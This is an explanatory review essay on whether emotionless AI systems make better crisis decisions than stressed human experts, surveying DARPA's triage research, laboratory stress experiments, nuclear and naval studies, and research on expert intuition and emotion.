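# Are Emotionless AI Systems Better Crisis Decision-Makers Than Stressed Human Experts?

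## The claim, and what a fair comparison requires

A crisis decision is a hard-to-reverse choice made with high stakes, little time and incomplete information. An emergency physician makes one when two patients are bleeding and only one operating theatre is free. People who face such choices are usually under acute stress, a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. For example, a pilot's pulse may jump when an engine fails on take-off. Researchers measure acute stress by heart rate, hormones or self-report.

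Engineers, military writers and academics have for some years proposed artificial intelligence (AI) as a calmer decision-maker in emergencies, since computers have no bodily stress response. Others doubt the idea because experienced people seem to use their feelings as information, and because AI systems can fail when a situation differs from the ones they learned from.

### Who makes the claim

Neil Shortland, who teaches criminology at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, leads a project on AI for the hardest emergency decisions, funded by a $3 million grant from the US defence research agency DARPA. UMass Lowell's announcement of the grant (2023) describes a doctor who hears of a mass shooting and in 20 minutes will have to triage, or sort by urgency, more than 200 patients. Shortland said that biases, hunger, tiredness and stress can skew even a highly qualified person's judgement,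 but that AI "eliminates those issues" and can be "the best version of a person each time". The team planned to put people through simulated emergencies, measure how their traits and values affected their choices, and build the best of those traits into a machine. Dozens of robots could then assess the wounded at once, all using one doctor's way of deciding.

The idea is still current. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI that mirrors human reasoning, includes a survey that describes a machine making life-or-death decisions much as respondents would want to make them if they had enough time and information.

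The military version of the claim is older. Around 2010, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave six reasons why armed robots might one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. Its designers can leave out anger and fear. It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to bend new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin repeats the view that this tendency helped cause the US warship Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His other reasons are that robots could have better sensors, combine information from many sources faster, and report violations by soldiers in a mixed unit. *Robots in War*, by Lin, Bekey and Abney, describes the same hope of robots free from vengeance and fatigue. A writer for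 The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, asks whether an AI partner could make up for commanders' fatigue and biases.

Most of Arkin's reasons concern what engineers could build, and Arkin admitted that it was too early to tell whether they would succeed. The article's data are about people. According to a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office, soldiers and marines with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Such a survey cannot easily separate the effect of anger from that of the combat that provoked it, and it does not compare people with robots.

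The strongest version of the claim requires only that a machine match the decisions a good expert makes on a good day, and do so for every patient, even at four in the morning in the sixth hour of a disaster. Crisis research supports the premise that stress impairs human decisions. According to the summary in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), under stress misjudgements increase, attention becomes more selective and people tolerate less complexity.

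Shortland's account has a difficulty, though, because the decisions at issue are rare ones that people have never trained for, and a machine that learns from examples will have few of them to learn from either. Shortland also lists bias with hunger and tiredness, but unlike those, bias can affect a computer. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that reliance on historical data can introduce it.

### The case for feelings

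Psychologists use the word affect for a feeling of goodness or badness, such as a doctor's relief when a child starts breathing again. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) compares affect to an alarm system, in which bad feelings signal a possible threat and a need to act. An affective cue is a feeling, such as unease, that a person uses as information about the situation. For example, a nurse might call a doctor because something feels wrong, even though the patient's readings are all normal. Several of the theories reviewed in *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* treat affect as a fast way of deciding when deliberate reasoning is impractical, as it is in many crises.

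Schwarz (2010) argues in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that whether such feelings deserve trust depends on their cause. The nurse's unease is valid information about her own response to the patient if the patient's appearance provoked it, but misleading if it is left over from a quarrel at home. People often cannot tell the difference. Schwarz and a colleague showed this in 1983 by telephoning people on sunny and rainy days to ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but this effect disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Once people had a reason for their gloom, they stopped treating it as evidence about their lives. The experiment supports this mechanism, but it involved mild moods and no urgency, so it doesn't show how well the mechanism works in danger.

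Acute stress complicates the argument for both sides because its sources are mixed. Part of a fire commander's fear comes from the fire, and part may come from too little sleep or the prospect of an inquiry. A machine with no fear avoids the second part but also lacks the first, which is useful.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, count AI's ability to generate ideas "without human bias or emotion" as a strength, but warn that acting without emotion, or very fast, may be a weakness in a political crisis. Leaders often have to imagine the opponent's position, or slow events down until tempers cool. Kenneth Payne of King's College London has argued that AI lacks the emotional basis of human strategic judgement "for better and for worse", and he repeats the phrase in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

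None of this proves that only a feeling can give the warning. Engineers can give a machine a different alarm, such as a measure of how far the present case lies from the cases in its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen mention a 2024 technical specification on the control of AI systems that already emphasises how a system reacts to uncertainty. The alarm would need to go off in the cases where an experienced nurse would have felt uneasy, and only tests can show whether it does.

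Experts bring intuition to their decisions as well as feelings. Expert intuition is a fast judgement based on recognising a pattern learned from experience, without step-by-step reasoning. A paramedic uses it when she glances at a collapsed runner and reaches for the defibrillator. Field researchers call one account of this skill recognition-primed decision.

AI systems have a matching weakness called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. One example is a hospital alarm trained on data from adult patients and then used on a children's ward. Sharma and Pursiainen write that in truly new conditions, a system may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. People also meet unfamiliar situations, and their stress tends to be worst there.

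### Three kinds of machine

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to arguments about "AI" in general, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. They write about the military, but the point also holds for hospitals and cockpits. The debate about crisis decisions mixes three types of system.

- Rule-based automation follows rules that its designers wrote. A collision-avoidance system in an airliner works this way: when another aircraft comes too close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend.
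- A trained predictor is a statistical model that learned from past cases to output a score or a class. Hospitals use such models as alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
- A language model is an AI system trained on text that reads a description of a situation and answers in words. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this type.

Military decision support has used all of them. Wood and colleagues describe systems of the 1970s that relied on intricate decision trees, later ones that learned patterns from data, and now language models that vendors advertise for writing briefings. A single product can combine them all. Palantir's MetaConstellation uses trained models to find vehicles in images, sends notifications when user-set rules are met, and takes questions in plain English. The machine's role also varies. In the triage phase of a DARPA programme, language models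 evaluated the options rather than making the decisions directly, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*.

Whether a machine is "emotionless" is therefore an easier question for some systems than for others. No one suspects that a collision-avoidance system panics. But a language model learned from text by people who were often frightened or angry, so researchers have reason to check whether it has an emotion-like state, meaning an internal pattern that represents an emotion concept and changes the model's behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. Eric Jing Du, an engineer at the University of Florida, studies a related subject, language models' attitude to risk. *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026) presents this attitude as a separate dimension from performance.

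### What "better" can mean

Average accuracy is the usual measure, and in emergencies it can badly mislead. Take an invented ward of 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are developing sepsis. An alarm picks out 16 of the 20 and also goes off for 98 of the 980 others. The 4 patients it passes over are misses, failures to act on a real danger. The 98 are false alarms, actions on a danger that is not there. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that are detected, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that are correctly left alone:

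sensitivity = 16 / 20 = 80%

specificity = 882 / 980 = 90%

The alarm classifies 898 patients correctly, or 89.8%. An alarm that never went off would classify 980 correctly, or 98%, but would miss everyone who needed help.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. With a lower threshold, the same alarm would catch more sepsis but raise more false alarms. People have thresholds too. A frightened doctor who admits everyone to intensive care has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. If a study reports only one of the two figures, readers cannot tell whether a better score reflects better judgement or a different threshold. The right threshold depends on the harm each error does, which is very different for a needless blood test and an untreated infection.

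A fair comparison must also assess speed, consistency and the worst case separately. Fast decisions help only if they are good enough, and a consistent machine can repeat the same mistake. Shortland's dozens of robots would all share one model, so a flaw in it could harm every patient, whereas the same flaw in a single doctor would harm only some. For a city or an army, the size of the worst failure may matter more than average performance.

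Some crises have no correct answer to score decisions against. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) introduced a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. The programme adapts a test from medical imaging to triage choices. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ differently, so a computer's line counts as comparable to a human's if it falls within the spread of theirs. This test can show that a machine decides like an expert, but a machine that decided better than all the experts might score worse because its choices fell outside the spread.

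DARPA also planned a blind comparison in which triage professionals would see decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm had made them, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasts willingness to delegate with technical measures such as error rate. Willingness to delegate is a reasonable measure of trust, but it does not measure survival, because a trusted system can still make fatal mistakes.

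### Three questions in one

The claim that emotionless AI decides better in a crisis contains three questions:

1. Does acute stress make experts decide worse?
2. Is the machine free of comparable disturbance?
3. Does that freedom produce better decisions?

The claim is true only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The first question is about experts, and results from students in a laboratory may not carry over to a surgeon with twenty years of practice. The third is the easiest to overlook, because a yes to the other two seems to settle the claim. But a system can be free of stress, as a pocket calculator is, and still be unable to triage patients.

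For the second question, disturbance has to be observable, such as a decision that changes when only the wording or emotional tone of the problem has changed. The effects of time pressure are harder to interpret, because a deadline can be a good reason to decide differently. In simulated nuclear crises that Payne ran between language models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of the games with one. GPT-5.2 won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. This reversal isn't visible in their overall win rates of 67% and 50%. The results don't show that either model was under anything like stress, but they do show that a system without emotions can still perform very differently when it faces a deadline.

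### Conditions of a fair test

A fair test would give the expert and the machine the same information. A written case description suits a language model, but it omits cues such as the smell of smoke or the colour of a patient's skin. Someone has also already chosen which facts to include, and choosing them is part of the work in a real emergency. A test can also be unfair to the model if the physician examines the patient in person and the model gets only a written paragraph.

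Both sides also need the same time limit. An expert with an hour to think is no longer making a crisis decision, and a machine's time should include the minutes someone spends typing in the facts.

The human experts must be under real stress, confirmed by heart rate, hormones or self-report. Testing the machine against rested doctors who read cases in an office doesn't show whether it has an advantage over doctors under stress. Any advantage it showed there would have nothing to do with stress, and a machine that lost might still have beaten the same doctors at the end of a night shift. Ethics limits how much stress researchers can impose, so they usually use simulators. Shortland's team planned a 3D triage simulation partly to check whether results from its computer tool held up in a more realistic setting.

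Finally, the test must include unfamiliar cases and report their results separately. If every case is routine, the test involves no distribution shift and the machine looks safer than it is. But using only freak events would be unfair to the machine, because most emergencies resemble earlier ones.

Different kinds of study meet different conditions from this list.

| Kind of evidence | What it can contribute | What limits it |
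|---|---|---|
| Stress experiments | Whether stress itself causes worse decisions | The danger is mild or simulated |
| Studies of expert intuition | How experienced people recognise a situation, and when feelings help them | Experts often describe their reasoning after the event |
| Accident investigations | How people and machines err when lives depend on them | Similar emergencies that ended well go uncounted |
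| Automatic systems in service | How a machine performs over years of real use | The tasks are narrow, and engineers chose them to suit a machine |
| Head-to-head tests | The accuracy of people and AI on the same cases | The people may be calm and the cases tidy |
| Crisis simulations | How language models handle threats, rivals and deadlines | No real outcome exists to score the choices |
| Tests for emotion-like states | Whether something like fear can alter a model's output | A change in output need not mean a worse decision |
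| Experiments on people and AI deciding together | Whether the pair does better than either alone, and how strong automation bias is (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) | Sessions are short, while habits of trust form over months |

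## Laboratory and simulator experiments on decisions under stress

To find out whether acute stress harms decisions, psychologists randomly assign volunteers to a stressed group or a calm one and give everyone the same task. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results comes from the stress and not from the kind of person who ends up in a stressful job. Most of the volunteers are students, but researchers have also studied naval officers and airline pilots in simulators.

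### How researchers produce and measure stress

The best-known way to induce stress in the laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026) describes a version used by researchers at the University of Melbourne. Each volunteer had five minutes to prepare a speech pitching for a dream job. The researchers then took away the notes, and the volunteer spoke for five minutes to two "experts" in lab coats, who filmed the speech and never smiled, nodded or answered questions. Five minutes of mental arithmetic followed, and the volunteer had to start again after any mistake. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports that the task was to count down from 2,047 in steps of 17. For comparison, the same volunteers talked about their hobbies with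 nobody watching on a different day, and counted up from zero in steps of 15.

In a simpler method, the volunteer holds a hand in water at 4°C or below. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, report that this raises cortisol and worsens mood less than the Trier test does. Some laboratories combine the two methods and have someone watch. In a third method, threat of shock, volunteers know that they may receive an electric shock. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as stress. Forbes and colleagues left such studies out because they induce anxiety rather than stress, whereas Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, accepted threat of shock combined with gruesome pictures.

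All of this is mild compared with a real emergency. A mock interview can embarrass a volunteer, but no lives depend on how it goes. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas graded stressors from 0 to 4 and gave the Trier test a 3. The top grade covers experiences such as 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war.

Stress is also hard to measure. In the Melbourne experiment, cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, rose clearly after the mock interview, but sweating did not differ reliably between the two sessions. Cortisol rose enough in only 27 of the 41 people analysed for the researchers to class them as responders. Among those 27, the size of the rise correlated only weakly (0.11) with how stressed people said they felt, and did not correlate significantly with pupil size or sweating. Researchers who define stress by cortisol may therefore classify different people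 as stressed than researchers who define it by self-report.

### Two bodily responses with different timing

The body has a fast response to stress and a slow one. In the fast response, nerves and the adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline. The heart speeds up and the skin sweats within seconds, and both return to normal within minutes of the threat ending. In the slow response, a chain of hormones triggers the release of cortisol, which frees stored energy and suppresses functions such as digestion. Cortisol rises within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressor.

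Both stress responses affect the brain. In *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making*, van Herk, Schilder and colleagues (2024) describe an inverted U, in which working memory suffers when noradrenaline or dopamine is either very low or very high. High levels reduce activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, and increase activity in regions that drive emotional and habitual behaviour. On this account, mild stress can improve thinking while severe stress can disrupt it, so two sound experiments may find opposite effects if they induce different levels of stress.

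Timing can have a similar effect. A fire commander who decides in the first minute has plenty of adrenaline and little extra cortisol. Half an hour later, if the danger has passed, adrenaline has fallen and cortisol has risen. *Later stages of acute stress impair reinforcement-learning and feedback sensitivity* (Ben Hassen, Molins and colleagues, 2023) reports that the early stages of stress seem to improve learning and make people more averse to losses, while later stages impair learning from feedback.

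Cortisol cannot fully explain how stress harms working memory. Shields and colleagues compared stress experiments with experiments in which volunteers took cortisol as a drug. The drug harmed working memory at first and improved it later, whereas the harm from stress grew with time. Even a modest 10 mg dose raises cortisol four to five times as much as stress does, so the difference is not due to too small a dose. Proteins that drive inflammation peak later than cortisol and may cause the delayed harm.

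In these experiments, volunteers typically start the decision task only after they have finished the interview or taken their hand out of the water. Forbes and colleagues excluded a study that gave people the task during the stressor. An emergency physician, however, has to decide while the patient is still bleeding, so the laboratory results apply better to the hour after an emergency than to the emergency itself.

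### Memory, flexibility and self-control

In a meta-analysis, Shields and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants to study how stress affects executive functions, the mental abilities that people use to plan and to control what they do. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between the average scores of the stressed and calm groups, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. A negative value means that stress made performance worse.

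| Ability | Studies | Effect of stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory: holding and updating information | 34 | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility: switching to a new rule | 6 | −0.30 |
| Cognitive inhibition: ignoring distractions | some of the 21 on inhibition | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition: stopping a habitual action | some of the 21 on inhibition | +0.30 |

These are small effects. If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of the calm group for a g of −0.20, and at about the 38th for −0.30. The flexibility estimate comes from only 280 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to −0.02, so the true effect could be moderate or close to zero.

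Stress had little effect on working memory when people had little to remember (−0.05, not significant) and a larger effect when they had a lot (−0.30). The harm also grew with the severity of the stressor, and it was larger in studies that controlled better for factors such as medication and smoking. For a demanding memory task in the best-controlled studies, the estimate was −0.52. A disaster combines severe stress with a heavy memory load, so the average of −0.20 probably understates the harm there, although no experiment has tested conditions that extreme.

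Stressed people were more easily distracted, but they were better at stopping themselves from making a response they had prepared. This improvement in response inhibition does not fit the popular picture of panic, but the evidence for it is thin. Roos and colleagues also objected to pooling such varied tasks in a 2017 commentary, and Shields and Yonelinas (2018), in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, accepted that the commentary had identified important limits of the method.

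### Risk and patience

Working memory is only one part of decision-making. A 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand in *Psychological Bulletin* examined decisions directly, using 32 datasets on choices under uncertainty, mostly from gambling tasks. Stressed people took more risks, sought rewards more and chose somewhat worse overall, with a standardised effect of 0.17. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and practically zero in tasks where it was not.

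Later and smaller studies do not all agree. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people gambled less often after stress when choosing between a certain win and a gamble with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning. The paper interprets this as a preference for the option that takes less thought, though it could equally be caution. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reports that findings on sex differences also conflict. Some studies found that stress makes men bolder and women more careful, others found that it makes men more careful, and a third group found no difference.

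The title of the 2024 review by van Herk and colleagues is firmer than its contents support. The team, from the University Medical Centre in Utrecht and the Dutch Ministry of Defence, was looking for drugs that could protect soldiers' decisions. It selected 44 articles: 24 about animals, 18 about people and two about computer models. The results were too varied to pool into one effect size. The review lists how stress affected decisions for only 23 of the articles: it impaired them in 15, had mixed effects in six, improved them in one and had no effect in one. Several of these studies used a drug such as yohimbine, which imitates the fast stress response, as the source of stress. The 15 impairments include a study in which stressed men took fewer risks and another in which they trusted other people less, and neither is plainly a worse decision.

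Another of the 15 reported that people whose cortisol rose became more impatient. Forbes and colleagues put the same study together with ten others and found no general effect. Their subject was delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Researchers usually describe it with this formula:

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Someone with a k of 1 per month values €40 in a month the same as 40 / (1 + 1) = €20 today. If stress makes people seek quick relief, k should increase.

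Acute stress did not reliably make people more impatient in 14 comparisons with 1,097 participants. The pooled effect was −0.18 (negative values mean more impatience), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20, which is wide enough to include a fair-sized effect. But most of the apparent effect came from one outlying study, and without it the estimate was −0.03, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.11. A 2014 meta-analysis had reported a moderate to large effect, but it included questionnaires about long-term stress. People with stressful lives often have less money, which can itself make them prefer cash now.

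### An experiment in which stress helped

Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, found that stress improved decisions. They put 61 students through a group version of the Trier test while 58 others read a scientific article aloud and did sums without an audience. Fifteen minutes after the stress test ended, everyone took a standard test of decision-making competence. For example, it checks whether people give the same answer whether the wording emphasizes an option's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether they know the limits of their knowledge.

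The researchers rescaled the scores so that the calm group averaged 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The stressed group averaged about 106. The estimated effect was 0.41, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.79, which barely excludes zero. Stress also widened the spread of scores, which suggests that it helped some students much more than others. One of the researchers' explanations is that a bad mood encourages more analytical thinking.

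The result counts against the claim that stress simply makes people decide worse. It counts less against the claim that stress makes people decide worse in a crisis, because the test asks about everyday matters and the students took it after the frightening part was over.

### When time runs out

The Melbourne experiment by Doroc and colleagues comes closer to a crisis, because its problems had a time limit and a correct answer. Its 42 participants, mostly students, saw eight items on a screen, each with a weight and a value. They had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination would reach a target value without going over a weight limit, then three seconds to answer yes or no. Each person did 72 problems after the mock interview and 72 on the calm day, and earned 70 Australian cents for each correct answer. Half the problems were hard and half were easy, and the correct answer was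 yes in half of them.

Among the responders, higher cortisol was associated with lower accuracy, but the average drop was small, at 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of cortisol. The researchers were surprised that the drop was no greater on the hard problems. They then noticed that people had used the full 40 seconds on 36% of the problems. On those, accuracy was 5.7 points lower on the stress day than on the calm day. On the rest, the difference was about one point and not statistically significant.

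Stressed people who ran out of time erred mostly by answering "no" too often. When the correct answer was yes, their accuracy (sensitivity, in the terms used for the sepsis alarm) fell to 57%, which is close to chance and 25 percentage points lower than when they answered in time. The same habit slightly raised their accuracy when the correct answer was no (specificity). Eye-tracking provided weak evidence about the cause. On these problems, stressed people looked at more of the items but spent less time on each.

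This is the most relevant of the laboratory findings but also one of the least reliable. The researchers did not preregister the study or plan the analysis of time pressure. They also did not randomize which problems people ran out of time on. People presumably ran out of time on problems they found confusing, so the confusion may have caused some of the drop. According to Open Forum, the team is running follow-up studies to see whether the result holds.

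The task complicates the comparison with machines because an ordinary computer can check all 256 combinations of the eight items in a fraction of a second. It would beat the calm students as well as the stressed ones because of its speed, not its lack of emotion.

### From students to professionals

Paramedics have practised many times for a cardiac arrest, unlike students facing a mock interview, but the few studies of professionals suggest that practice does not completely remove the effect of stress. Van Herk and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which soldiers under moderate stress more often mistook friends for enemies and fired. They also cite studies in which, after a highly stressful event, paramedics made more errors in medical tasks and police communicators made more errors in a complex mental task. The soldiers' errors are hard to reconcile with the finding that stress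 makes people better at holding back a response. Perhaps the soldiers could have held their fire but misjudged whom they were looking at.

Airline pilots are useful to study because they regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with problems such as a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded promptly and correctly when an emergency came in the familiar form used in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same emergency came unexpectedly. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall, once with warning and once by surprise. The pilots followed the procedure they had learned less closely when they were surprised.

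Surprise differs from stress, though, because it both frightens people and leaves them less time to prepare, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects. A machine would not be frightened, but it would still have to recognise what was happening.

### Stress as a number in nuclear safety

Risk assessments of nuclear power plants include the chance that an operator makes a mistake, so engineers need to estimate how much stress raises it. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published estimates in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For an experienced operator following a step-by-step procedure, the handbook multiplies the normal probability of error by 2 under moderately high stress and by 5 under extremely high stress. For a novice, the multipliers are 4 and 10. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the commission published in 2005, uses 2 for high stress and 5 for extreme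 stress, so an action that normally goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts would go wrong twice under high stress and five times under extreme stress.

The multipliers are less exact than they look because they rest largely on specialists' judgement. Nobody has observed enough operators in meltdowns to count their errors. For extreme stress, Swain and Guttmann also drew on older military research. In one study, American bomber crews described emergencies they had survived. In another, the US Army led recruits to believe that mortar shells were landing closer and closer to them, and as many as a third of the new recruits ran away instead of doing the task that would have stopped the shelling. No ethics committee would allow that experiment today, and the behaviour of frightened recruits in a field is doubtful evidence of how trained operators would behave in a control room. The multipliers are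 reasonable as a cautious allowance in a safety calculation, but people arguing for replacing experts shouldn't treat them as measurements of how much worse experts decide under stress.

### Training and decision aids in the US Navy

After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study the teams that defend warships against aircraft and find ways to improve their decisions. In 1999, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described the programme's last big experiment.

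The participants were experienced officers training to become department heads, with at least 48 hours of practice on the simulator. They worked in teams of six at computers that imitated the displays in a ship's combat centre. Each team included a commanding officer, a tactical action officer and specialists in identifying aircraft and in electronic warfare. The officers talked over headsets, and role players read out scripted messages. Each team went through four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, and had to detect aircraft, work out which were threats, warn them and decide whether to fire.

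The scenarios contained dilemmas from real operations. Under the rules of engagement, the team could not warn an approaching aircraft until they had checked that it had left its own country's airspace. But the Gulf is narrow, and a hostile aircraft could often fire on the ship from inside that airspace, so a team that followed the rule might have almost no time to act. Relatively inexperienced students often mishandled such situations.

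The programme tried two remedies, a computer display and training. The display supported the two senior officers' decisions and could replay a scenario afterwards, so the team could stop at the critical moment and discuss it. The full set of training courses took about 12½ hours, which the researchers cut to five and a half. The shorter version had a computer course on decision-making, a short workshop on teamwork, and practice scenarios in which the team briefed itself beforehand and reviewed its own mistakes afterwards. The researchers gave priority to decision-making and teamwork over managing stress, which accounted for only 11 of the 77 learning objectives in the original courses.

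According to Johnston and colleagues, earlier experiments had shown that the training and the display each improved performance under stress. The new experiment was to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither, and four teams had finished when the paper was written. The trained teams took part for two days and the others for one, so any advantage could come partly from the extra instruction and practice. Observers had also struggled to agree on how well a team had done. Every team faced the same demanding scenarios, with no calm version for comparison, so the experiment could test whether preparation helps officers under pressure, but not how much the pressure itself harms their decisions.

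## Studies of expert intuition and of what emotion contributes

People who would rather trust an experienced commander than a machine often mention gut feeling. The phrase covers two ideas with separate evidence, that experts recognise patterns and that feelings steer people towards good choices. Recognition and feeling can occur separately, as when a chess master spots a winning move without feeling much or a frightened beginner feels dread without recognising anything. The difference matters here because a trained predictor also recognises patterns but isn't designed to feel.

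### How fire commanders decide

In a study first presented in 1986, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco examined how fire commanders make good decisions when they have no time to weigh options. They asked experienced commanders to describe one unusual and demanding incident each. According to Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, the sample was 26 firefighters, 16 of them chiefs, with an average of 23 years of experience. Their incidents ranged from car rescues to fires at oil tank farms, and the researchers asked about 156 decisions in all.

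The researchers had expected the commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. But there was evidence of any such comparison in fewer than 12% of the decisions. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and took the action that usually suits it. Klein's team called this a recognition-primed decision. It has three steps:

1. **Recognise.** The commander matches the scene to a familiar type, and a plausible action comes to mind.
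2. **Simulate.** He imagines carrying out that action in this particular building.
3. **Adjust or reject.** If the action works in his imagination, he orders it. If it has a flaw, he changes it. If he can't easily fix the flaw, he goes on to the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

The method is fast because the commander stops at the first action that will work, though he may never think of a better one.

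Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant who led a hose crew into a house with a fire in the kitchen. They sprayed the fire, but it roared back. They sprayed it again with as little effect, then stepped back into the living room. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor where they had stood collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but Klein questioned him and found a more ordinary explanation. The living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the fire was strangely quiet because the floor muffled it. The scene did not fit the pattern of a kitchen fire, and the lieutenant felt uneasy before he could say why.

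Interviews like these are a good way to learn what experts notice, but they are much weaker evidence that experts decide well. The commanders chose which incidents to describe and relied on memory. A lieutenant who felt uneasy and pulled his crew out of a sound house would have had no notable incident to report, so false alarms are probably missing from the record. The researchers also didn't check whether a different action would have saved more of the building.

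The model suggests that stress might do the most harm when a commander imagines how a plan will unfold. That step takes deliberate effort, unlike recognition, which is automatic. Since stress impairs working memory, a stressed commander might recognise the fire correctly but overlook a flaw in his plan. The interviews could not test this.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired experts. Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, had spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong. The two worked together for several years and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A person can only recognise what he or she has had a chance to learn, so they set two conditions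 for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

The expert's confidence is not one of the conditions, because people feel confident when their information forms a neat story, even if the information is poor.

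Ordinary house fires meet both conditions. A building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander sees many fires and soon learns how each one ends. But the same commander may have no relevant experience of a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding, an example from Kahneman and Klein. Experts often have gaps like this in their expertise, and they can't always tell where the gaps are.

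An emergency ward meets the conditions unevenly. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly regular environment, and a physician who suspects a heart attack soon gets a blood test that confirms it or rules it out. Feedback is poorer on patients who go home, because the physician may never hear if one of them dies in another hospital. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

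A nuclear crisis barely meets either condition. No leader has been through enough of them to learn from the results. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The comparison is imperfect, because a leader in a crisis is trying to predict the next hour or day. Some parts of the job may be learnable. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983, could draw on his knowledge of the warning system.

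Machines that learn from examples have similar requirements. According to Kahneman and Klein, an algorithm needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions unlikely to change. A nuclear crisis is therefore a bad place to trust either a trained predictor or a hunch.

Where enough cases exist, simple formulas are usually at least as accurate as people. Kahneman and Klein report a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The formulas did best where the cues were weak. Kahneman and Klein also expect machines to outperform people where the cues are so reliable that the main danger is a lapse of attention.

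Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the scores the same way every time. The clinicians had no emergency to deal with, so acute stress does not explain their inconsistency.

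In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about unfamiliar problems. Kahneman said he would trust intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly unique, but he accepted that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition. Klein said that a gut feeling is an important piece of data that people should evaluate deliberately, which is hard to do in an emergency such as a house fire.

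### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The evidence that feelings guide choice comes largely from people with brain damage. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a patient known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes because of a tumour. EVR still did well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, but he could not plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners. Patients like him also reacted weakly to emotional pictures and events. Damasio suspected that the weak emotions caused the bad decisions.

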